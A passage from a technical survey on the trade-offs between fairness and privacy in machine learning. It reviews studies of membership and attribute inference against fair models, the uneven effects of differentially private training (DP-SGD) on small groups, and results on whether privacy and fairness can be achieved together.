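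Chang and Shokri (2020) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* that training a model to be fair can increase this risk. They used the reductions method to train decision trees that satisfied equalized odds almost exactly on the training data. The three datasets covered 16,672 law students, 24,391 bank customers and 4,302 COMPAS defendants. They divided each dataset into four subgroups by demographic attribute and true outcome, and gave the observer a separate cutoff for each subgroup. The table shows the risk for the subgroup they call "unprivileged", which the ordinary model served worst.

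| Dataset (attribute) | Subgroup's share of records | Risk: ordinary model | Risk: fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (race) | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Law school (sex) | 2.5% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| COMPAS (race) | 15.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 12.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| COMPAS (sex) | 39.9% | 56.9% | 59.1% |

The "unprivileged" subgroup here need not be a demographic minority. In the law school data divided by race, it was white students with the unfavorable outcome. In the bank data, it was customers aged 25 or older with the favorable outcome. Fair training exposes the people whose outcomes are hard to predict, and they may not be the people the fairness requirement was supposed to help.

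Chang and Shokri attribute the added risk to memorization. A small or varied subgroup may have no clear pattern to learn, so the easiest way to reduce errors on it is to fit the model to individual records. The results for the white law students with the unfavorable outcome fit this explanation. The fairness constraint reduced their privacy and raised accuracy on their training records from 43.4 to 54.3 percent, but accuracy on new people in the subgroup rose only from 10.8 to 11.8 percent.

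More complex models can memorize more of their training data. The constraint raised the risk for this subgroup from 56.1 to 58.3 percent when trees were limited to five levels, and from 87.4 to 95.5 percent when they were limited to fifteen. These figures are close to a worst case because Chang and Shokri gave the observer the best possible cutoff, which nobody could find without knowing the training set.

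The risk also depends on how the developer makes the model fair. In an experiment with 2,500 invented records, the subgroup most at risk made up about 2 percent of the data. The reductions method raised that subgroup's risk from 63.9 to 68.8 percent, while post-processing, which adjusts the decisions of a finished model, lowered it to 55 percent. Post-processing doesn't retrain the model, so it can't cause more memorization. But in this experiment it produced equality mostly by making worse decisions about other people. Accuracy for people in the larger group with the same outcome fell from 84.7 to 47.9 percent.

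### Fair models that are harder to attack

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When Fairness Meets Privacy* that fair training made membership inference harder. They studied neural networks that classify photographs of faces, for example by whether a celebrity is smiling. They trained the networks on data in which the sexes were unevenly represented, then applied methods that reduce the resulting bias. These methods made the networks less confident about most training photographs, which made those photographs harder for an observer to distinguish from ones outside the training data.

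They then considered an observer who has scores from both the original and the fair model. Fair training changes the scores of members and nonmembers differently, so the difference between a person's two scores is an additional clue to membership. An observer could get both sets of scores by querying an online service before and after its owner corrects a bias, and could even report the bias to prompt the correction.

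| Photographs | Attack accuracy: original model | Fair model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| UTKFace | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| FairFace | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

Comparing the original model with the fair one improved the attack by only one or two percentage points over attacking the original alone. Most of the exposure therefore comes from the original model, and replacing it with the fair one protects people only if nobody has kept the old scores.

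*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to attribute inference, using more than 400 models. Fair models were again harder to attack with existing methods, because their training had removed some information about sex from the features the networks extract. Attacks were again more effective when the attacker compared the original and fair models.

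These results conflict less with Chang and Shokri's than they seem to. Tian and colleagues mainly report averages over everyone, which can hide a large risk to a small subgroup. In the law school data divided by race, the average risk across the four subgroups, weighted by size, rises only from about 52.5 to 53.4 percent, while the risk for one subgroup rises by more than ten points. The kind of model and the fairness method probably account for much of the remaining difference.

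*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, supports this explanation. It tested five fairness methods on decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks, using six real datasets and one synthetic dataset. No method lowered the risk consistently. The reductions method lowered it most for random forests but did poorly on single trees and neural networks. Post-processing brought the risk close to the level of guessing, as it nearly had in Chang and Shokri's experiment, but changed accuracy unpredictably across subgroups.

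The smallest subgroups were the most exposed whichever fairness method the researchers used. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation. If the groups differ enough that each mostly affects its own part of the model, leaving one person's record out of training changes the model's score for that person by an amount proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of their subgroup. A record in a subgroup of 50 then has about 20 times as much influence on its own score as one in a subgroup of 1,000, so its presence in the training data is much easier to detect. Fair training doesn't change the subgroup's size, though it can strengthen or weaken the effect.

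### Reconstructing the attribute from a fairness guarantee

Membership inference shows that a record was used in training, but an observer may instead want to know a missing part of the record. Ferry and colleagues considered an observer who knows everything about the people in the training data except their demographic attribute. The observer also has the model's predictions for those people, and similar records of other people that include the attribute.

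The observer first guesses each person's attribute from the other features. If the model is known to satisfy demographic parity, the observer can check whether the guesses give equal approval rates. Suppose they labeled 100 past applicants as women and 100 as men, and the model approved 20 of the supposed women and 40 of the supposed men. If the true approval rates were equal, some of the labels must be wrong. Changing 14 of the approved "men" to women makes both rates about 30 percent, and the observer picks the 14 they were least sure of. Ferry and colleagues wrote a program that finds the set of changes with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for changing a guess is larger if the observer was more confident in it.

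The table shows the share of people whose attribute the observer got right, when the developer had made the model fair by post-processing.

| Dataset (attribute) | First guess | Corrected using demographic parity | Corrected using equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (sex) | 80.8% | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| Texas public health coverage (age) | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Texas income (race) | 69.0% | 75.6% | 69.3% |

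Models trained with the reductions method gave similar results. Equal opportunity helps the observer very little because it constrains only the predictions for people with the positive outcome, who were a minority in these datasets.

Keeping the fairness requirement secret offers little protection. The observer can measure the model's gaps on their own records and assume that the developer controlled the smallest one. In the Texas income data, an observer using this method guessed correctly 74.3 percent of the time for models with demographic parity, compared with 75.6 percent when they knew the requirement. Differential privacy doesn't stop the correction, because the correction relies on statistics about whole groups.

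But the fairness guarantee added at most about seven percentage points to the accuracy of guesses that were already mostly right. Most of the leak came from ordinary features that correlate with the attribute, and removing the fairness requirement would not change that part. The observer also started with the complete training records except for the attribute, which a former employee or a business partner might have but most outsiders would not.

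### What an audit can give away

When only a bank's compliance team holds the demographic attributes, model developers may still be allowed to ask that team how large the gap between groups is. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) proved in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that the answers can reveal the attributes. The developers already know each model's decisions and the other features of everyone in the test data.

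In the lending example, suppose the compliance team reports the approval rate in group A minus the rate in group B. If two models make the same decisions except that the second approves one more person, the gap rises by 1/800 when that person is in A and falls by 1/200 when they are in B. The direction of the change reveals the person's group. The two models are almost equally accurate, so the request would not look suspicious.

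Learning everyone's attribute this way takes about as many questions as there are people. Fewer are enough when one group is small, because the developers then need to find only its few members. If $n$ is the number of people in the test data and $k$ the size of the smaller group, the number of questions grows in proportion to

$$k\,\log(n/k)$$

With 10,000 people and a minority of 100, this expression is about 460, though the actual number also depends on a constant factor. Small groups are therefore at greater risk here too.

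A few audits a year would not require that many answers, but fair training might. A bank could let its developers use the reductions method by having the compliance team report the gap in every round, but each report would be another answer about the same people. Reporting only a pass or fail doesn't remove the problem. Ferry and colleagues describe earlier work in which a developer reconstructed the attributes after a third party told it only whether each successive model was fair. Hamman and colleagues propose adding enough noise to the answers to make them differentially private, which makes the audit less exact.

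### What a loan decision reveals

An observer may learn someone's group from a single decision, without access to the model or its training data. In the lending example, 100 of the 500 applicants with a low signal are in B, so an observer who knows only that an applicant has a low signal would estimate a 20 percent chance that the applicant is in B. Learning the decision changes this estimate by an amount that depends on the bank's rule.

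| Rule | Chance of B if approved | Chance of B if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, most accurate | (approves none) | 20% |
| Group-aware, most accurate | 100% | 0% |
| Group-aware, equal opportunity | 100% | 14.5% |

Both group-aware rules approve low-signal applicants only if they are in B, so an observer who sees one approved knows that applicant is in B. Under the equal-opportunity rule, the lottery hides B's 68 refused applicants among A's 400, but the 32 who get loans can still be identified. The group-blind rule reveals nothing new, because it refuses everyone with a low signal. High-signal applicants keep their privacy under all three rules, since the bank approves them whatever their group.

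The observer needs to know the applicant's signal, the bank's rule and its decision. A loan broker could learn all three from experience. They would only have to notice that the bank approves people with poor credit files from one community but not from another.

A group-blind rule can also reveal the group if it uses a feature the observer can't see. In the earlier version of the example with a credit union account, which 10 percent of A and 90 percent of B have, about 34 of every 49 low-signal applicants the bank approves are in B. An observer who knows that an applicant has a low signal, but not whether they have an account, can therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the applicant is in B from 20 to 69 percent when they see an approval. An observer who already knows whether the applicant has an account learns nothing more from the decision.

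### Whether fairness protects the attribute

In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) argue that fairness can help keep a demographic attribute private. They consider an observer who sees only the model's output. If both groups get the same mix of decisions, a decision carries no information about group membership.

The argument gives an exact limit for yes-or-no decisions. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the approval rates in the two groups. The observer's strategy consists of two numbers: the probability $g_1$ of guessing A after an approval, and the probability $g_0$ of guessing A after a refusal. The observer is right about members of A with probability

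$$g_1p_A+g_0(1-p_A)$$

and right about members of B with probability

$$1-g_1p_B-g_0(1-p_B)$$

The average of the two is the balanced accuracy. It counts both groups equally, so an observer can't score well just by naming the larger group every time. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[1+(g_1-g_0)(p_A-p_B)\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(1+|p_A-p_B|\big)$$

The inequality holds because $g_1$ and $g_0$ are probabilities and can't differ by more than 1. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore one half plus half the demographic parity gap. In the lending example, the most accurate group-aware rule approves 50 percent of A and everyone in B, so the observer can reach 75 percent by guessing B after every approval and A after every refusal. Under the equal-opportunity rule, the gap is 16 points and the limit is 58 percent. The group-blind rule has no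 gap, so the observer can't do better than 50 percent.

Aalmoes and colleagues tested this on census, criminal-justice, medical and photographic data, using race and sex as the attributes. When models were trained without a fairness requirement and gave a yes-or-no decision, the observer's balanced accuracy ranged from 53 to 78 percent. Training for demographic parity with the reductions method brought this close to 50 percent, but it also made the models less accurate, by about 15 percent on the census data and 5 percent on the medical data. A developer who needs demographic parity anyway gets this protection with no further loss of accuracy, but the loss is large if privacy is the only goal.

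Equalized odds doesn't give the same protection. In the first section's example, 50 percent of applicants in one group and 30 percent in the other would repay. A bank that satisfies equalized odds approves 50 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second. This 12-point gap lets the observer reach a balanced accuracy of 56 percent.

A bank that also publishes its scores reveals more, because two groups can have equal approval rates and still have different scores. On the census data, the observer could infer sex from ordinary models' decisions with a balanced accuracy of 58 percent, and from their scores with 68 percent. The figure for scores can fall to 50 percent only if the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups.

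The limit also depends on the gap among the people the observer is guessing about, which may be larger than the gap in the training data. In Chang and Shokri's law school experiment, fair training reduced the equalized-odds gap by race to 0.2 percentage points on the training records, but the gap was 11.2 points on new records. A gap in approval rates can also reappear on new records. *Dikaios* (2022) finds that the risk of attribute inference from fair models varied widely when group proportions changed, and warns developers that the effect of fair training on privacy is hard to predict.

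The protection can disappear completely if the observer also knows the person's features. In the extreme case, one feature has opposite meanings in the two groups, so a bank that uses group membership would approve people with high values in A and people with low values in B. If half of each group has a high value, the bank approves half of each group. Demographic parity then holds exactly, and someone who sees only the decisions can do no better than guess an applicant's group. But anyone who also knows the feature can identify every applicant's group. For example, an applicant with a high value must be in A if approved and in B if refused.

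The proof above still works if we apply it separately to people with the same features $x$. The gap that matters is then the one between their approval rates:

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\big|\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid x,A]-\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid x,B]\big|\Big)$$

Demographic parity equalizes only the overall approval rates, so it doesn't limit this gap. Among low-signal applicants in the lending example, the gap is 100 points under the most accurate group-aware rule and 32 points under the equal-opportunity rule. A group-blind rule makes the gap zero for every $x$, even if the overall approval rates are far apart. The observer may still be able to guess the group from the features, but seeing the decision doesn't improve the guess.

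To protect the attribute from both kinds of observer, a bank has to be group-blind and satisfy demographic parity. The group-blind rule in the lending example happens to satisfy parity too, but it refuses all 60 of B's low-signal applicants who would have repaid.

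## How differentially private training affects smaller groups

Group-blindness and demographic parity limit what a loan decision reveals about an applicant's group, but they don't stop an observer from working out whose records trained the model. Differential privacy limits how well an observer can do this. Developers of neural networks usually achieve it with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which restricts how much the model can learn from any one record. This restriction reduces accuracy, often mainly for small groups, because the model has few records from them and depends heavily on each one.

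### How DP-SGD works

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient for a training record shows how a small change in each parameter would change the network's error on that record. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a random batch of records, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times. DP-SGD adds a limit and some noise to each repetition:

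1. Draw a random batch and compute the gradient of each record separately.
2. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ shrinks to length $C$ but keeps its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to $C$.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
5. Add the privacy cost of this update to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the privacy budget.

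As a formula, the update is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big[\sum_{i} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\,z^2C^2 I)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$, $B$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ sets the amount of noise. Because no record can change the sum by more than $C$, noise in proportion to $C$ is enough to hide whether any one record was there.

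Clipping to a maximum length of 1 leaves a gradient of length 0.8 unchanged but shortens one of length 4 by three quarters.

### Who has the long gradients

In logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a probability $p$ from features $x$, the length of a record's gradient is

$$|p-y|\cdot\|x\|$$

that is, the size of the model's error times the length of the feature list. Suppose two borrowers both repaid their loans and both have features of length 5. If the model gave the first an 84 percent chance of repaying, the error is 0.16 and the gradient has length 0.8. If it gave the second a 20 percent chance, the error is 0.8 and the gradient has length 4. Clipping therefore leaves alone the records that the model already predicts well and weakens those it gets wrong.

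A model usually learns the most common patterns first. If members of a small group follow a different pattern, the model still predicts poorly for them after its errors on most other people have shrunk, so their gradients stay large. The same can happen to a large group whose records are unusually varied.

Clipping can also reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a batch has 80 people from group A, each with a gradient of length 0.8, and 20 from group B, each with a gradient of length 4 that points the opposite way. Without clipping, A's gradients add up to 64 and B's to 80, so the update helps B. With a clipping length of 1, the totals are 64 and 20, so the update helps A and hurts B. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) identifies such changes of direction as the main cause of unequal accuracy. Its remedy shrinks all gradients by the same factor.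 Dividing them by 4 gives totals of 16 and 20, so the update helps B again, but both totals are smaller compared with the noise.

The noise is equally large whatever a group's size, so it matters more for a group with only two or three members in a batch. It also matters more for people near the threshold, because a small random shift in the model can flip the decision for an applicant with a score of 51 percent but not for one with 95 percent. For this reason, the survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) suggests that group size may not be the main factor. It draws on work such as *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, which traces the disparity to properties of both the data and the model.

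### The first evidence

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) revealed the unequal effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, where they trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. They kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the network recognized 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s. With DP-SGD and a privacy budget of 6.23, it recognized 77 percent of 8s and 98 percent of 2s.

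Accuracy on the 8s was 93 percent with clipping alone or noise alone, neither of which is differentially private, but it fell sharply with both. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. After clipping, the 8s could contribute at most 2 or 3 to the gradient sum, against noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 in any given direction. Without clipping, their gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise. With both clipping and noise, the 8s' average gradient was still 110 units long after 60 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the common digits, so the network was far from having learned the 8s. More training used up the privacy budget without closing the gap.

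Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in tasks closer to real use. They trained a network to classify the gender of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. They also trained models to classify the sentiment of tweets. The models learned the 60,000 tweets in standard American English almost perfectly with or without privacy, but private training made them much worse on the 1,000 in African-American English. The tweet result is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had added an emoji that revealed the sentiment to most tweets so that the private model could learn the task at all.

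Group size did not fully explain the results, even in these experiments. In a test on photographs of animals and plants, reptiles were relatively rare, yet the private model did well on them. Demelius and colleagues review follow-up studies that found unequal effects with only slightly unbalanced groups and with large privacy budgets. These studies also found that a majority group could lose the most accuracy if its gradients were larger.

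### Whether better settings remove the disparity

Developers choose settings such as the step size, the batch size and the clipping length before training a model. Researchers had often tuned these settings for an ordinary model and reused them for the private one. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023), Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues attributed much of the disparity to this practice. When they chose settings specifically for the private model, it was not necessarily less fair than the ordinary one.

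This can't be the whole explanation, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already used the step size that worked best for their private digit model. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues compared how well the model ranked people within each group, while most earlier studies compared accuracy. Demelius and colleagues reanalyzed their figures and found that reusing settings had significantly widened the ranking gap on only two of five datasets. Better settings removed the added disparity on only one of those two.

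Demelius and colleagues then ran their own tests on six datasets, with a privacy budget of 5. Each cell in the table gives three percentages, one for each model: the ordinary model, a private model with the same settings except for the clipping length, and a private model with its own settings. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Data (groups compared) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized-odds gap |
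|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 85.6 / 84.9 / 85.3 | 11.3 / 12.0 / 11.8 | 6.6 / 8.2 / 6.5 |
| COMPAS re-arrest (sex) | 65.3 / 54.6 / 64.8 | 4.9 / 11.5 / 2.7 | 24.4 / 7.3 / 28.5 |
| Employment (vision difficulty) | 83.3 / 83.2 / 83.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 41.8 / 47.7 / 47.6 |
| Faces (eyeglasses) | 96.1 / 93.8 / 94.4 | 5.4 / 9.1 / 9.3 | 17.1 / 26.9 / 25.4 |
| Digits (8 and 2) | 97.8 / 89.8 / 91.9 | 8.8 / 33.4 / 36.3 | not applicable |

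Tuning the settings for the private model, instead of reusing existing ones, always made it more accurate overall. It removed the extra accuracy gap only on the COMPAS data. There, the model with reused settings was barely better than predicting no re-arrest for everyone, which would be right 52 percent of the time, so tuning mostly repaired a model that had failed to learn. On the faces and digits, the private model's accuracy gap remained much larger than the ordinary model's even after tuning. On the sixth dataset, bar exam results by sex, private training with reused settings lowered accuracy by more than three points without significantly widening the accuracy gap.

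The apparent effect of private training depends heavily on the measure used. In the employment data, judged by accuracy alone, private training did no apparent harm to people with vision difficulties, who make up about 2 percent of the records. But the equalized-odds gap grew by six points, and the difference in rates of positive predictions grew from 38.5 to 41.4 points. Tuning did not significantly improve either measure. On COMPAS, the failed model had by far the smallest equalized-odds gap because it gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

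Demelius and colleagues also compared results across every combination of settings they tried, up to 384 per dataset. Private models with high accuracy tended to have similar accuracy gaps, so a developer would gain little by searching for settings that were both accurate and fair. Settings that worked well for the ordinary model gave less predictable results. The method that shrinks all gradients equally usually did no harm. But when each method used its own best settings, this one significantly narrowed the accuracy gap only on the faces (from 9.3 to 8.0 points) and the digits (from 36.3 to 25.6).

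The networks were small, and two of the comparisons involve eyeglasses and digits rather than demographic groups. Demelius and colleagues based each significance test on five training runs per model and did not correct for the large number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results are still a good reason to tune a private model directly, but they offer little reason to expect that tuning will make it as fair as a non-private one.

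### The privacy cost of tuning

Hyperparameter tuning can reveal information about the training records, because the best settings depend on them, and the reported privacy budget usually leaves out this leakage. Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that choosing settings from non-private runs can leak private information even if the final run is private.

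Running every trial privately is safer but uses more of the budget. In the worst case, the developer publishes every trial and the budgets simply add up, so 384 trials with a budget of 5 each would have a combined budget of 1,920, which guarantees practically nothing. Papernot and Steinke proved that, under certain assumptions, the additional leak is modest if every trial is private and the developer uses a suitable selection procedure. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) derived a better guarantee for trials that use DP-SGD. It also tried to measure the leak directly and, according to Demelius and colleagues, found hardly any in practical settings, where the attacker doesn't control how the developer evaluates the trials.

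Training choices can also weaken privacy protection without exceeding the privacy budget. Researchers often recommend larger batches, larger steps and more training to improve a private model's accuracy at a given budget. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that such choices also weaken the model's protection in practice. If two models have the same budget, the more accurate one may therefore reveal more.

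### How large the effect can be in theory

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved a limit on how much private training can change a model's fairness. Let $F_k$ be a measure of how group $k$ fares compared with everyone, such as its true-positive rate minus the overall one. With high probability,

$$\big|F_k(\text{private})-F_k(\text{ordinary})\big|\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\chi_k\,\frac{\sqrt p}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

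where $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of training records and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. The factor $\chi_k$ is large when the model is unsure about many people in the groups being compared.

The proof first shows that the noise moves the private model only a limited distance from the ordinary one, and that this distance shrinks as the number of records grows. It then shows that a small movement can change the prediction only for people near the decision boundary, so fairness can't change much if few people are there.

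Mangold and colleagues calculated a limit on how much private training can change the fairness of logistic regression, with a privacy budget of 1 and noise added once, to the finished model. The equal-opportunity measure could change by at most 10.4 percentage points with 182,339 photographs of celebrities, and by at most 0.17 points with about 1.5 million census records. The limit was meaningful only with about 100,000 records or more.

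This result is consistent with the large gaps in the digit experiments. The proof requires a type of error function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. Even if the formula applied to them, it would allow a much larger effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit network had 431,000 parameters and about 55,000 training images, so $\sqrt p/n$ was several thousand times as large as in the census example. The limit also applies only to the difference between the private model and the ordinary one, so the private model can still be very unfair if the ordinary one was.

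Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyzed a simple neural network directly. They assumed that each record contains a feature that reveals its class, along with irrelevant noise, and that some features are common and others rare. In their upper bound on a group's error, the part due to privacy is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,\|u\|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the privacy noise in the average gradient. The other three quantities correspond to three sources of disparity:

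- **Feature strength** ($\|u\|$). Noise does more damage when the feature that identifies a group's correct label is faint.
- **Clipping** ($\Lambda$). This factor is smaller for groups whose gradients lose more of their length.
- **Imbalance** ($\gamma$). A group with a tenth of the share of the data has ten times the privacy error in this bound, if the other quantities are equal.

At a given noise setting, $\sigma$ is inversely proportional to the batch size. The last factor therefore depends on how many members of the group are in a typical batch, as in the digit experiment. A larger dataset with larger batches can help a small group even if its share of the data stays the same, which fits the result of Mangold and colleagues.

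Xu and Chen's experiments agree with the theory but don't test its three parts separately. In their synthetic data, the largest of the four groups also had the strongest feature, and the smallest group had the weakest. With real digits, most of those that the private model misclassified were badly written, which suggests that people with unusual records can get less accurate predictions even in a large group. But a non-private model would also be less accurate on badly written digits.

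Another common remedy is to train the network on public data first and use DP-SGD only to adapt it to the sensitive records. Xu and Chen cite evidence that this can greatly reduce the side effects of private training, but they found that it works poorly when the two datasets differ. In one test, they rotated the images used for adaptation, and accuracy fell from 91 percent with no rotation to 37 percent at 67.5 degrees. A small group that is also rare in the public data may therefore gain little. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started with networks trained on a large public image collection, but private training on images of faces and of animals and plants still affected groups unequally.

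### Unequal protection with the same budget

Small groups get lower accuracy but the same formal privacy guarantee as everyone else. That guarantee only sets an upper limit on what a record can reveal. At a privacy budget of 10, it allows one person's data to make an output about 22,000 times as likely, so actual exposure could still differ greatly between groups.

In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these differences with membership inference. They trained hundreds of models, randomly including or leaving out each record, and gave the observer a separate error cutoff for every record. The risk score is twice the observer's accuracy minus 100 percent, so random guessing scores zero. The table shows the gap in average risk between the most and least exposed groups for an ordinary model, DP-SGD with a budget of 10, and a modified version of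 DP-SGD.

| Data | Risk gap, in points: ordinary / DP-SGD / modified | Accuracy: ordinary / DP-SGD / modified |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.92 / 3.54 / 2.92 | 95.9% / 94.5% / 92.6% |
| Faces | 1.75 / 1.19 / 0.74 | 85.9% / 86.8% / 84.6% |
| Law students | 0.90 / 0.59 / 0.43 | 89.8% / 89.7% / 89.6% |
| Census income | 0.42 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 85.0% / 84.9% / 84.9% |

DP-SGD narrowed the gap everywhere but did not close it. In older tests, which use one cutoff for everyone or one for each group, DP-SGD had appeared to widen the gap slightly on the digits. Yang and colleagues argue that those tests miss much of the risk to individuals.

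Groups that contributed more to the model's updates were more exposed. The modified version therefore estimates each group's contribution during training and gives groups that contribute more a shorter clipping length. The estimates also need noise, which uses a little of the privacy budget, and the developer must know everyone's group during training. The change lowered accuracy by about two points on images and barely affected it on the tabular data. But the gaps in the tabular data were already tiny. A gap of 0.27 points means the observer's accuracy differed by less than 0.14 percentage points between groups.

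This remedy may conflict with efforts to equalize accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) also gives each group its own clipping length, but does so to reduce the unequal loss of accuracy. If a small group has long gradients, a longer clipping length lets the model learn more from the group's records but hides them less well. Yang and colleagues report that outcomes were no less fair with their version than with DP-SGD, but that it did not correct the existing unfairness.

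### Weighing a group's benefit against its exposure

Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, proposes to judge benefits and privacy risks together. On this view, a group that involuntarily bears more risk should get proportionally more from the system. For each group $g$, Naidu calculates

$$\frac{R_g}{\max(\delta_g,\,0.001)}$$

where $R_g$ is the rate of positive predictions and $\delta_g$ is the overfitting gap, the model's accuracy on the group's training records minus its accuracy on new ones. The overfitting gap limits how well a simple form of membership inference can work, and calculating it doesn't require an attack. A model passes if the ratio is the same for every group.

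In one experiment, a model trained without differential privacy read online biographies and predicted whether each person was a professor or a nurse. It predicted "professor", the favorable outcome, for 86 percent of men and 33 percent of women. The overfitting gap was 2.9 points for men and 4.5 for women, so women's records were more exposed. The rate of favorable predictions divided by the overfitting gap was about 29 for men and 7.5 for women.

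This standard usually conflicts with demographic parity. If a model approves 40 percent of both groups but has overfitting gaps of 2 and 4 points, the ratios of approval rate to overfitting gap are 20 and 10. Both standards can hold only if the overfitting gaps are equal, and DP-SGD does nothing to ensure that. With a very strict privacy budget of 0.1, the overfitting gaps are so close to zero that the ratio measures almost nothing beyond the difference in positive predictions.

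More fundamentally, the proposed measure can get worse when privacy improves, because Naidu compares groups by subtracting one ratio from the other. If better privacy halves both overfitting gaps, both ratios double and so does the difference between them, even though both groups are safer. In the biography experiment, the difference was 22 without differential privacy and between 209 and 349 with budgets of 0.5 or more. On census income data by race, the measure also favored the model without differential privacy.

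The measure is even harder to interpret when a positive prediction is harmful. Naidu reports that black defendants in the COMPAS data were doubly disadvantaged, with more predictions of reoffending and greater exposure. But at a privacy budget of 5, the average overfitting gap was 0.65 points for black defendants and the same for everyone else, so the difference in ratios came mainly from the predictions. A model could also improve black defendants' ratio by memorizing more of their records, even though that would only hurt them.

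Naidu presents the standard as one ethical position among several, and says that people who reject it can still compare the overfitting gaps directly, using only the model's accuracy on each group's training and test records. But in these experiments a direct attack did barely better than guessing against every group, so the differences in exposure that the ratio is meant to compensate for were very small.

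## Training for fairness and differential privacy together

Private training often reduces accuracy most for small groups, so a bank that adopts it has a good reason to add a fairness requirement. But the two goals interfere with each other, because the developer has to measure gaps between groups to make a classifier fair, and differential privacy adds noise to those measurements. The noise distorts them most for groups with few records. Theorists have proved that no useful classifier can satisfy the strictest forms of both goals, but practical methods are possible for slightly weaker forms.

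### The impossibility result

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) asked whether a private learning algorithm can always return a classifier with equal error rates across groups. They considered an algorithm that sees the whole population instead of a sample, which should make the task easier. They found that no such algorithm with pure differential privacy, where the allowance $\delta$ is zero, can satisfy equal opportunity and also be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision (summarized in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, 2021).

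The original proof has an error. It relies on a population in which the classifier supposedly violates equal opportunity, but Sushant Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, pointed out that the true-positive rate there is 100 percent in both groups. Agarwal proved the result with a different argument:

1. If the algorithm can return a certain classifier for one dataset, it can return it for every dataset. Changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a positive probability can't become zero. Changing one record after another leads from any dataset to any other.
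2. Suppose the algorithm guarantees that its output is fair on the data it receives. Since it could return the same classifier for any other dataset, that classifier must be fair on all of them.
3. Only a constant classifier is fair on every dataset. Any other classifier approves someone in one group and refuses someone in the other. (If the two people it treats differently belong to the same group, anyone in the other group gets a different decision from one of them.) Now imagine a dataset in which everyone has the features of one of these two people, and some people of each kind repay while others default. The classifier approves every repayer in one group and none in the other.

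In the lending example, a bank limited to constant rules would have an error rate of 41 percent instead of 26.4 percent.

The last step produces a gap of 100 percentage points, so tolerating a gap of 5 or even 50 points doesn't avoid the problem. Agarwal's version therefore covers approximate fairness, and it also applies to demographic parity and equalized odds. But it requires every possible output to be fair, however unlikely.

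This requirement forbids unfair classifiers even when the algorithm would almost never return them. Suppose two datasets differ in 100 records and the privacy budget is 1. A classifier that the algorithm often returns for one dataset may be $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times less likely for the other. If the classifier is unfair on the other dataset, the algorithm breaks its fairness guarantee, even though this would never harm anyone in practice. The second step of the proof fails if the algorithm only has to be fair with high probability. Cummings and colleagues also proved that a private algorithm can learn accurately and be approximately fair with high probability. A practical method needs both relaxations, approximate fairness and a high-probability guarantee, because random noise would make two rates exactly equal only by luck.

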